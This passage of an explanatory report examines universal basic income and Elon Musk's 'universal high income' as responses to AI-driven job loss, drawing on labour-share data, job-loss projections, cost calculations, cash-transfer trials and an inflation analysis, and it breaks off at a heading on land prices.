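# Universal Basic Income and Universal High Income as Responses to Job Loss from AI

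## What the two proposals are and what problem they answer

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no work requirement. Universal high income (UHI) is the entrepreneur Elon Musk's term for a payment to everyone that is large enough for a comfortable life without work. UBI is a much older idea, and people have argued for it for reasons unrelated to automation, such as reducing poverty and increasing personal freedom. The new argument for both proposals is that most people of working age live on wages, and if artificial intelligence (AI) lowers what employers will pay for human work, those people will need income from somewhere else.

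### Basic income, minimum income and high income

A basic income is "a periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on ...", according to the Basic Income Earth Network, the international charity that published Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026). The payment is periodic, so it arrives at regular intervals, usually monthly, rather than as a one-off grant. It is made in cash rather than food or housing vouchers, so recipients choose what to buy. It is universal, so a surgeon and an unemployed cook both receive it. It is individual, so each adult in a couple gets the full sum, whatever the other earns. It is also unconditional, so nobody has to work, look for work or attend a course to keep it.

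People often confuse UBI with a guaranteed minimum income, which tops income up to a set level and shrinks as other income rises. Suppose both are set at $1,000 a month. Someone with no earnings receives $1,000 under either scheme. Someone who earns $600 still receives $1,000 of basic income, but only $400 of minimum income if the government withdraws a dollar of support for each dollar earned. That rule leaves the worker no better off for having worked, so many designs withdraw about 50 cents per dollar instead. The worker then receives $700, and the payment runs out at earnings of $2,000. High earners get no minimum income, whereas they do receive UBI but return at least as much in tax. If wages disappeared, far more people would qualify for the full top-up, and the two schemes would look similar.

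Mureithi describes a trial in which the research group OpenResearch paid about 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The payments were unconditional but not universal, because all the recipients had low incomes.

UHI, like basic income, would go to everyone, but the payments would be larger. It usually also assumes a different future. Supporters of a basic income tend to picture a minimum income for people who still earn, or could earn, something on top. Musk's version of UHI, as Semafor reported it in April 2026, assumes that robots and AI will produce so many goods that prices fall and everyone can live well. The payment would then be most people's whole income, perhaps for life.

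This report uses $1,000 a month for each adult as its benchmark for a basic income and $5,000 a month for a high income. Andrew Yang campaigned on the smaller amount in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. The $5,000 figure is only an illustration and should not be attributed to Musk, since Semafor's report of his pitch gives no amount.

Private-sector employees earned an average of $38.10 an hour and worked an average of 34.4 hours a week in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Over 52 weeks, that comes to about $68,000 before tax. The basic payment of $12,000 a year equals roughly 18 percent of that amount, and the high payment of $60,000 equals roughly 88 percent.

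### How AI could lower wages without causing unemployment

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), measures the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, including benefits. Its usual figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of US gross domestic product, and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labour.

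On this measure, which goes back to 1947, the labour share was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, a revised figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A broader measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also fell, to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

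Much of the decline behind these records came before AI was in wide use, and rising prices explain a good deal of the latest drop, so the records are not good evidence of AI's effects. In the second quarter of 2026, the price of business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent, while labour costs per unit of output rose at 1.3 percent. Still, pay can fall behind while the economy grows. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.2 percent, while hourly compensation after inflation fell 0.1 percent.

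The theoretical case that AI would push the share down much further turns on whether AI complements human workers or replaces them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set this out in a small model. Human cognitive work, H, and AI services, AI, combine into a total cognitive input, S:

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω describes how easily one input can stand in for the other. A negative ω means that each needs the other, as when a lawyer uses AI to search documents but still has to argue the case. An ω between 0 and 1 means that AI can do the whole job alone. If each input earns what it contributes, the model implies that workers' total pay, divided by the total income from AI services, equals

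β/(1 − β) × (H/AI)^ω

Suppose the supply of AI grows a hundredfold while the supply of people stays the same. If ω is −0.5, the ratio rises tenfold, because AI becomes plentiful and cheap while human work stays scarce, and the gains go to workers. If ω is 0.5, the ratio falls to a tenth. The direction of the change depends on the sign of ω, and nobody can yet measure what ω will be for future systems.

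Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output triples while the labour share halves, average pay still rises by half. Wages fall when a machine can do the same task for less than a person now earns. Once software can do an hour of bookkeeping for $5, an employer has little reason to pay a bookkeeper $30 for it. The bookkeeper can keep working for close to $5 an hour, or compete for other jobs and push pay down there. Neither choice adds to the unemployment count. Growiec and colleagues likewise write that unemployment depends partly on how low a wage people will accept.

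Wages can also fall when a machine does only part of a job. Neil Thompson of MIT, speaking on a Goldman Sachs podcast, gave the example of taxi drivers. Knowing the streets was the expert part of the work, and satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary. Many more people could then drive for a living, so earnings fell while the number of drivers grew. In proofreading, spell checkers removed the easy part and left the harder editing, so pay rose and fewer people did the work. Thompson expects AI to produce cases of both kinds.

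A shift of income from labour to capital would hurt most households because few own much capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for holdings of public stock.

### Displacement, lasting wage decline and an economy with little work

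"Job loss from AI" can refer to three quite different situations, and a remedy that suits one may fail in another.

In temporary displacement, workers lose their jobs and later find others. They need money, and perhaps help with retraining, until the new job starts, although the damage may last longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers aged 35 and over are affected most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer.

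A lasting wage decline leaves people in work at lower pay, so unemployment insurance does not help them. They need a supplement that continues while they earn a wage. A basic income provides this, but a minimum income does so only if the government withdraws it slowly as their earnings rise.

In an economy that needs little human labour, payments would have to replace wages for most of the population, and a tax on wages could no longer fund them. A basic income of $1,000 a month is a useful addition to a low wage, but in this economy it would be many people's only income. UHI is a proposal for this situation, so the case for it is weaker the more remote the situation is.

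### Employment in late 2026

Mass unemployment has not occurred. The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The labour force was about a million people smaller than a year before, so unemployment fell without any rise in the number of people at work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that wages grew 3 percent over the year while inflation was 3.7 percent. Economists disagreed about what the figures meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that hiring had stalled because few people remained to hire.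 The November figures give little support to another possible explanation, that discouraged workers had stopped looking and were no longer counted as unemployed. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million.

AI accounts for a visible but small part of job losses. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with some 164 million people at work. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI. In June, Goldman separately estimated that AI was reducing employment growth by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects.

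The number of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Building data centres has added work. Goldman estimated that employment in the construction trades involved was 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

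According to Goldman's economists, the losses are also concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry, where unemployment among young workers now exceeds the rate for the industry as a whole. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, describes a late-October memo in which Goldman found effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI in the Census Bureau's latest count, so we can infer little from today's figures about the effects of wide adoption.

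### Two projections of job loss

In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the share of US workers AI will displace over ten years from 6–7 percent to about 9 percent, or 15 million people. Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics team, said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that he assumes full adoption of AI will raise productivity by 15 percent, then applies the historical relation between productivity gains from technology and displaced workers. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) gives that relation as 0.5 to 0.6 percent more job destruction for each 1 percent of productivity growth. At the top of that range, a 15 percent gain yields the 9 percent estimate. Goldman had also switched from counting the stock of unemployed workers to counting the flow of workers out of jobs, so the higher estimate does not by itself mean that the outlook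 had worsened.

PYMNTS's headline is more alarming than the forecast behind it. Fifteen million jobs lost over ten years is 1.5 million a year, and American employers already eliminate about 29 million jobs annually while creating about 30 million. If most displaced workers find a new job within a year, about 1.5 million more people would be unemployed at any time. That is just under one percent of the labour force, which fits Briggs's estimate that AI will add less than one percentage point to unemployment in any year. If finding a job took two years, unemployment would rise by about 1.8 points.

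Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated on the same podcast that net job losses, after counting new jobs, would be "less than two to four percent" within five years. Briggs expects no net loss in the long run, but Acemoglu expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than AI that helps them. Acemoglu considers robotics the largest unknown because physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

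They disagree about where new jobs will come from. Briggs argues from the historical record that new kinds of work created by technology account for about 85 percent of American job growth over the past 80 years, and that a 5 percent rise in the pace of job creation would absorb everyone displaced in the forecast. Acemoglu answers that no law of economics makes job creation keep up with job destruction. The historical record also comes from machines that could do only some tasks, which left people free to move to the rest. Growiec and colleagues consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than a person. New kinds of work might still appear at the old pace, but employers would have no particular reason to hire people to do it.

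## The case for a basic floor paid to everyone

Supporters of a basic income developed their case for economies in which nearly everyone could find some kind of work, so most of it does not depend on machines taking every job. The best-known philosophical version of the case is about freedom.

### Freedom to refuse, and a base under wages

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs set out that version in his 1995 book *Real Freedom for All*. He distinguishes formal freedom, which people have when the law protects their rights and nobody coerces them, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do what they might want to do. A cleaner with no savings or other income has the legal right to leave a bullying employer, but she cannot afford to use it. Van Parijs argues that a just society should give the people with the fewest opportunities as many as it can, by paying everyone an unconditional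 income at the highest level the economy can sustain. A work requirement would defeat the purpose, because the cleaner would again depend on an employer for her income.

The standard objection is that people who surf all day would live off people who work. Van Parijs answers that much of what anyone earns does not come from their own effort. Everyone inherits natural resources and technology from earlier generations, and having a good job is partly luck when other people could do it equally well but cannot get it. A tax on those advantages, shared equally, redistributes value that no worker created alone. Philosophers still dispute whether this is fair to people who work hard at jobs nobody envies. Van Parijs's argument grows stronger as output depends more on accumulated technology and less on present labour.

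In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the political philosopher Karl Widerquist describes a basic income as raising the lowest possible income, which in a market economy today is zero. Whatever people earn or own comes on top of it. "Basic" here means underneath everything else, and the payment can be any size. Widerquist therefore regards Musk's universal high income as a new name for a generous basic income.

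In a post of April 2026, Musk recommended federal cheques as the remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Widerquist, responding to the post, thinks the problem is low and uncertain pay rather than unemployment. After half a century of automation, unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, but pay has stagnated, inequality has grown and jobs have become less secure. People whose occupations disappear usually find work again, but often at the bottom of the labour market, where by Widerquist's account minimum-wage workers live worse than they did in the 1950s. He therefore sees no reason to wait for mass unemployment and calls a basic income already "overdue".

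Conditions in late 2026 fit this description better than Musk's. Unemployment is low, but wages have not kept up with prices. Widerquist does not separate automation from other possible causes of weak pay, such as the decline of unions, so his history is poor evidence of what AI in particular will do. But an income floor would help low-paid workers whatever the cause of their low pay.

Andrew Yang, by contrast, made automation the main reason for the payment. *Radical Proposal* (2021), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives his forecast that technology would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years. More than half of that time has passed, and the forecast now looks much too high, or at least much too early. Goldman's estimate for the coming decade is 9 percent.

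Yang's practical arguments do not depend on the forecast. If everyone receives the same $1,000 a month, nobody is ashamed to take it and no official has to decide who qualifies. He points to the $46.5 billion that Congress authorised in pandemic aid to renters, 89 percent of which had not gone out eight months later. Targeted schemes look cheaper, but some of the people they are meant for never get the money.

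Critics say it is regressive to send $1,000 a month to people who do not need it, but that depends on the tax that funds the payments. Yang proposed a value-added tax, which each company in a supply chain pays on the value it adds. If companies passed a 10 percent tax on to customers in full, a person would have to buy $120,000 of goods a year to pay as much in tax as the $12,000 they received. Nearly everyone would receive more than they paid, so the tax would raise far less than the payments cost.

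### Gross cost and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the sum of all the payments. The net cost is that sum minus what recipients pay in taxes to fund it. Suppose a country has three inhabitants who each receive $12,000 a year, and a 30 percent tax on earnings funds the payments in full.

| Person | Earnings | Payment | Tax | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
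| Ben | $30,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| Carla | $90,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 | −$15,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000. But Ben returns $9,000 of his payment and Carla returns all $12,000 of hers, so the net cost is $15,000. Carla pays that $15,000 in addition to returning her payment, and it goes to Ana and Ben.

A guaranteed minimum income could leave all three with the same incomes as a basic income would. The government would send Ana $12,000 and Ben $3,000, and tax Carla $15,000. Its budget would then show $15,000 of spending instead of $36,000, so advocates consider the gross figure misleading. But the net figure doesn't show the tax rate. Under either scheme Ben loses 30 cents of each extra dollar he earns, on top of his existing taxes, and he may decide to work less.

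Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach, of Georgetown University in Qatar, put the net cost of ending official poverty in the United States this way at 2.67 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). They set the payment at $16,000 a year for each adult and $8,000 for each child. That is just above the 2024 poverty line of $15,940 for a person living alone, which the benchmark payment of $12,000 would not reach. They then imagine a 50 percent surtax on all other income, so that a household's net benefit, N, is

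N = U − 0.5Y

where U is the household's total payment and Y is its other income. The surtax stops when N reaches zero. For a single adult that happens at an income of $32,000, and for a couple with two children at $96,000. Adding up N for every household below its own break-even point, from Census Bureau survey data, gives $783.7 billion for 2024. The gross cost is $4.86 trillion, or nearly 17 percent of GDP. About 130 million people would gain, and the official poverty rate would fall from 10.6 percent to roughly zero.

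The calculation covers only the cost of the payment. Widerquist and Rossbach do not say who would pay the $783.7 billion. They keep existing benefits in place, although the surtax applies to those too, and they assume that nobody changes how much they work. Because the surtax would be added to existing taxes, the couple with two children would lose between 58 and 70 cents of each additional dollar they earned below the break-even point. Lowering that rate would raise the net cost, but Widerquist and Rossbach leave the size of the increase to later research.

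The net cost also rises faster than the payment, because a larger payment raises the break-even point and makes many more households net recipients. Increasing the payment by half, to $24,000 for each adult and $12,000 for each child, makes the net cost about two and a half times as large, at $1.93 trillion, or 6.59 percent of GDP.

All these figures are for an economy where most people earn wages. If Ben and Carla lost their jobs, the tax on earnings would raise nothing, and the net cost would rise to the full $36,000.

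### Results of the cash trials

Researchers have tested Widerquist and Rossbach's assumption that people would work as much as before. The most detailed American evidence comes from the three-year OpenResearch trial. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people chosen by lottery to receive $1,000 a month with 2,000 who received $50. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income had averaged about $29,900 in the year before, so the $1,000 payment raised it by about 40 percent. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), a US federal agency that reviewed the trial, records that 58 percent of participants were employed.

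Recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their participation in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back on work by a similar amount, so for each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Mureithi notes that more than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

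Vivalt and colleagues also looked for benefits that might make up for the lost work. They expected that the extra money might let people hold out for better jobs, but when they asked in detail about pay and conditions, they could rule out even small improvements. There is only suggestive evidence that younger recipients studied more. Recipients' wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

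The results from Germany are more encouraging, though the trial was much smaller. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, in which a charity gave 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. The comparison group had 1,580 members. Everyone was aged 21 to 40, lived alone and was not unemployed at the start. According to social security records, recipients were as likely to have a job as the comparison group, although the trial was too small to rule out effects of less than about five percentage points. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours less a week, close to the American figure. About 3 percent switched to part-time work, and about 3 percent more were in training or education.

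*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found significant gains in mental health and life satisfaction. According to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (May 2026), an update from the university of one of the trial's leaders, about 80 percent of the improvement in wellbeing and freedom of decision was still detectable more than a year after the payments ended. It is hard to say why the American gains faded while the German ones mostly lasted. The German recipients mostly had jobs and no dependants, and they lived in a country with a stronger welfare state, so the payments may have met a different need.

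The German trial also bears on Van Parijs's argument. Many recipients told the researchers that a safety net had strengthened their bargaining position at work, and Susann Fiedler, one of the trial's leaders, says that having the option to leave changes how people experience a job. Yet recipients did not change jobs more often, although Bernhard and colleagues had expected them to. Together with the lack of improvement in American job quality, this suggests that a three-year payment makes people feel freer but does little to move them into better work. A lifelong income might do more, since people could refuse a bad job without worrying about when the payments would end.

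From January 2017, Finland ran a trial that paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, as Prochazka (2026) recounts in *How basic income became impossible to ignore*. They did not have to prove that they were looking for a job, and they kept the money if they found one. One recipient, Sini Marttinen, welcomed the end of "the bureaucracy, the reporting" and later opened a restaurant with two friends. But Bernhard and colleagues cite an evaluation that compared recipients with people on ordinary unemployment benefits and found no effect on employment. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, reported in 2020 that recipients who answered its survey were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain, though most of the people it contacted did not answer.

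American cities have run dozens of smaller pilots, and advocates often cite the hopeful ones. In 2021 Stanford HAI pointed to early results from Stockton, California, as a sign that payments to poor people reduce unemployment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviews 122 American pilots. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four of those that paid at least 500 people, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

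The larger trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and chance alone can produce large swings in groups that small. But the largest pilot, in Los Angeles, paid 3,202 people and lost 55 percent of its original sample, compared with an average loss of 37 percent across the pilots. The American evidence suggests that $500 to $1,000 a month leads a few people in every hundred to stop working and others to work slightly fewer hours.

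In poor countries, cash payments tend to increase work rather than reduce it. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, summarises a pooled analysis of 115 studies covering 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Recipients worked more on average, and their income, food security and psychological wellbeing improved.

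The charity GiveDirectly runs the trial that comes closest to a universal payment. In the Kenyan villages it selected, every adult receives about 75 cents a day, and in some villages the payments are due to last 12 years. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that recipients worked no less overall, but many moved from wage labour to their own businesses. In an earlier survey, during the pandemic, recipients reported less hunger and depression than people in other villages.

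GiveDirectly is also paying as many as 230,000 adults in Malawi about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person (Knight, 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*). In the village of Kamala, residents bought the area's first refrigerator and began to sell chilled water. Cash can raise employment in a place like this because people have business ideas but lack the money to start. Dennis Egger, an Oxford economist who has studied GiveDirectly's programmes, finds that each dollar produces about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, with only slight price rises. A country that funded a basic income from its own taxes could not expect the same boost, because the taxes would offset the spending added by the payments.

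### Why an economy without jobs would be different

The recipients in these trials were mostly poor, and in nearly all the trials the money came on top of whatever they already had. A worker who lost a job paying the average American private-sector wage to AI and received $1,000 a month would still be more than $50,000 a year worse off. No trial has measured how such a person fares after several years.

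The AI Dividend project comes close to testing a basic income as a response to job loss from AI. It is paying $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI, according to the Basic Income Earth Network's *The term “basic Income” in this article* (2026). The initial funding of $300,000 is enough for 25 of them. The network objects to calling the pilot a basic income because the payments go only to selected workers. The group is also far too small to reveal any but very large effects.

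The payments were also temporary. People who know the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs and skills, so a permanent income might reduce work more. Corinth and Mayhew cite evidence pointing in both directions. American lottery winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for each dollar of unearned income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and one study found no effect on employment there, but the payment is small, at $1,606 in 2019.

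The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, too few for their spending to affect rents or their decisions to affect wages. If the whole country received the money, employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work, or workers might accept lower wages because they had another income. Bernhard and colleagues describe both possibilities and say that effects at that scale are hard to predict. Donors funded the trial, so nobody had to pay higher taxes for it. The people around the recipients also kept working, whereas in an economy with few jobs they would be out of work too.

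Such an economy would also change which results matter. Researchers designed these trials largely to find out whether free money makes people work less. If employers no longer need the work, a drop of an hour or two a week would do society little harm. The important question would be how people live when the payment is their whole income for decades. The wellbeing results are the closest thing to evidence on this, and they are inconsistent even over three years.

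### The underclass objection

A payment near the poverty line makes sense for someone who is between jobs or wants to leave a bad one. It is enough to get by on, and anyone who wants more can earn it. People whom no employer will hire don't have that option. Their income would stay near the poverty line for life while the owners of AI systems grew richer. They would have enough to eat, but they would remain at the bottom of society, and their children might too.

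Advocates answer that a basic income need not be low. Widerquist and Van Parijs have both argued for decades for the highest sustainable amount. Prochazka describes a debate over the amount at the Basic Income Earth Network's 2016 congress in Seoul. Some members wanted the definition of basic income to require an adequate sum, so that governments could not pass off a token payment as one. Others feared that this would rule out small payments that could grow. The network left the amount out of its definition and passed a separate resolution supporting a stable income that, combined with social services, would be high enough to help end material poverty and allow people to take part in society. It also opposed cutting services where that would leave vulnerable people worse off.

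This answer preserves the principle, but the objection still holds for $1,000 a month as a lifelong income. A person shut out of work would still be better off with that sum than with nothing. Whether the payment grew would depend on how the law adjusted it. US GDP per person was about $86,000 in 2024, so $12,000 a year was 14 percent of it. If the payment rose only with prices while real output per person doubled, it would buy as much as before but fall to 7 percent of GDP per person, and people with no other income would fall much further behind everyone else.

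The falling cost that Widerquist cites as good news has the same cause. In 2024 dollars, the net cost of his poverty-line payment hardly changed, from $756 billion in 1967 to $784 billion in 2024. It fell from more than 9 percent of GDP to 2.67 percent mainly because the economy grew more than threefold while the payment stayed the same after inflation. A payment that kept pace with the economy would answer the underclass objection much better, but growth would not reduce its cost as a share of GDP in this way.

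## The case for a universal high income

A universal high income would directly address the underclass objection, because people whom no employer would hire could live comfortably instead of near the poverty line. The case for it depends on a forecast that machines will produce far more than people do today. Musk has made that case over a decade in interviews and short posts rather than in a detailed plan, so the proposal has to be pieced together from those remarks.

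### Musk's statements from 2016 to late 2026

Musk at first spoke of a basic income. He said in a television interview that there was "a pretty good chance" of one because of automation, and added, "I'm not sure what else one would do" (Morris, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, 2016).

In the autumn of 2023, Musk began to speak of a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. The basic income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?*, quotes him using the phrase that September at a meeting on AI safety, while describing a future in which nobody would need to work. Musk used it again in November, on stage with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. At the same event, he compared AI to a "magic genie" that grants unlimited wishes, as Rasley recounts in *A Radical Solution To The AI Driven Unemployment Problem*.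 Musk was predicting how well people would live, and had not yet proposed a payment.

In February 2025, President Trump said he was considering sending taxpayers cheques for a different reason, to return a fifth of the savings from DOGE, his administration's campaign to cut federal spending. Musk was then the public face of DOGE. Barrington (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that households might have received as much as $5,000 each, but only if DOGE saved $2 trillion. The proposal never became law, though it did at least have an amount and a source of money.

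On 17 April 2026 Musk wrote that a universal high income "via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. When asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied that everyone could have one because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). In June he again recommended sending money "directly to the people from the Treasury", and in July he told *The Economist* that the Treasury should "issue people checks".

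Since July, Musk has added little about the cheques and has named no tax to fund them. At the White House on 29 September, he called a universal high income the most likely outcome and promised everyone better medical care than he gets. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Musk answered that jobs had always changed, citing the clerks who once calculated bank interest by hand. The example fits badly with his April post, because computers replaced those clerks without ending the need for human work, and people who can move to other jobs don't need the government to replace their wages for life.

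Musk now also pledges to give away shares. In October the AI company Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead, and pledged one share of SpaceX, his space and AI company, to every child in America (Chapman, *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, 2026). In November he and SpaceX doubled the pledge to two shares, worth about $255 per child and nearly $18 billion in all.

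This time it is clear who pays. *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, diluting existing owners by about 0.5 percent, and Musk will supply the other half from his own holdings. He has since promised another share every year. But a gift of capital to children does not replace an adult's lost wage. The $255 equals about 5 percent of one month's benchmark high payment, and families generally cannot sell the shares for up to five years.

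The shares will go into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025. According to FAIRtax's *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, Musk had earlier called another donor's gift to those accounts a nice gesture but said there would be "no need to save money". He still says the Treasury would pay for the universal high income itself, which would require taxing, borrowing or having the central bank create the money.

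### Large cheques, low prices or a share of output

"Universal high income" can mean three different things, and Musk moves between them.

The April post describes large federal cheques, which Congress would have to authorise. The government would have to find several times the cost of a basic income every year. In an economy with few wages to tax, most of that money would have to come from the owners of capital or be newly created. Prices would also have to stay under control, because if $5,000 a month came to buy only what $1,000 buys now, the high income would buy no more than a basic income.

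The talk of genies and penthouses suggests that prices will fall so far that a modest cheque will buy a great deal. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and longtime ally of Musk, has used the example of $3,000 a month in an economy where AI sharply lowers prices, according to the news aggregator particlenews. Suppose a comfortable life costs $5,000 a month today, including $1,700 in rent. If rents stay the same, Diamandis's payment leaves $1,300 for everything else, which now costs $3,300, so those other prices must fall by about 61 percent. A payment of $1,000 would not cover the rent, however far other prices fell.

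Prices that low would require several breakthroughs at once. Hilotin's *Elon Musk*, a Gulf News article on the White House event, lists cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, plentiful energy and computing power, and better AI medicine. Companies would also have to pass their savings on to customers, and a robot maker with no serious competitor could keep them as profit instead.

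The third possibility is an equal share of a much larger output. The economics blog MishTalk describes Musk's idea as one in which AI automates most production and the public shares in the revenue. The payment would then be a percentage rather than a fixed sum, so it would rise with the economy. This requires a lasting public claim on the income from AI, through either taxes or ownership of the companies.

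In the clearest version of the proposal, Santens would start the payment at 25 percent of GDP per person, a figure he takes from Van Parijs. His 2024 figure for GDP per person is $6,900 a month, which makes the payment $1,725. At that share, it would reach $5,000 only after GDP per person had nearly tripled. The theoretical ceiling is 100 percent, which would leave nothing for wages or profits.

Abundance alone would not produce any of these versions of universal high income. Low prices do not help someone with no income, and a small group of owners can keep the gains from a richer economy. Each version needs a rule that gives people money or a claim to it, and Musk's forecast about robots does not include one.

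### The inflation argument

Musk's reason for thinking that the cheques would not push up prices is that output will grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". Economists often set out the relation between money and prices as

M × V = P × Y

Here M is the amount of money, V is the number of times each dollar changes hands in a year, P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services sold. If V stays the same, prices rise when money grows faster than output and fall when it grows more slowly. Imagine an economy with $100 in which each dollar changes hands once a year. The government creates another $50 and gives it to the public.

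| Situation | Money | Units of output | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| Payment, no growth | $150 | 100 | $1.50 |
| Payment, output up by half | $150 | 150 | $1.00 |
| Payment, output tripled | $150 | 300 | $0.50 |

Musk expects something like the last row. In April he argued that if robots raise output, the government must issue dollars to people to avoid "massive disinflation". Disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, but he seems to be worried about deflation, in which they fall. Deflation hurts borrowers, because someone who owes $100 has to give up twice as many goods to repay it when prices halve. In an economy like the one in the last row, issuing some new money would help.

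So the arithmetic is sound, but it justifies a single payment more easily than payments for life. Suppose output triples to 300 units and then stays there. The government can raise the total money to $300, which will return the price to $1. If it creates another $200 for the next year's cheques, $500 will be spent on the same 300 units and the price will rise to about $1.67. However high output already is, it has to keep growing to absorb new money every year without raising prices. Otherwise the government has to take money back out of circulation, usually through taxes.

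Widerquist makes a similar reply. He grants that Musk's prediction is possible but calls it "wishful thinking" to rely on it year after year. He expects that the people who gain from the payments will eventually spend so much more that the government will have to discourage spending by wealthier people, and he considers a well-targeted tax the best way to do that. I don't see how a large, permanent payment could avoid such a tax, at least once growth slows. The tax would serve to restrain total spending, so the government would need it even if it could create all the dollars it wanted.

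Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser in India's finance ministry, objected that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". But a government that issues its own currency can always make payments in that currency, so the danger in the United States is that the payments would buy less and less, not that the government would go bankrupt.

Timing also matters because people can spend a cheque the day it arrives, while output grows only after companies have built the robots, factories and power stations. During construction, companies compete for electricity, materials and skilled workers, which pushes prices up. If the government in the example creates its $50 in the first year and output reaches 150 units in the fifth, the price rises to $1.50 before it falls back to $1. Until it does, anyone living on savings or a fixed pension can buy less.

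The wait could be long, by Musk's own estimate. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as expecting work to become optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports his forecast that deflation could eventually happen. US inflation was 3.7 percent in November 2026, so sending large cheques now would push up prices that are already rising.

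### Why land could become dearer while goods become cheaper

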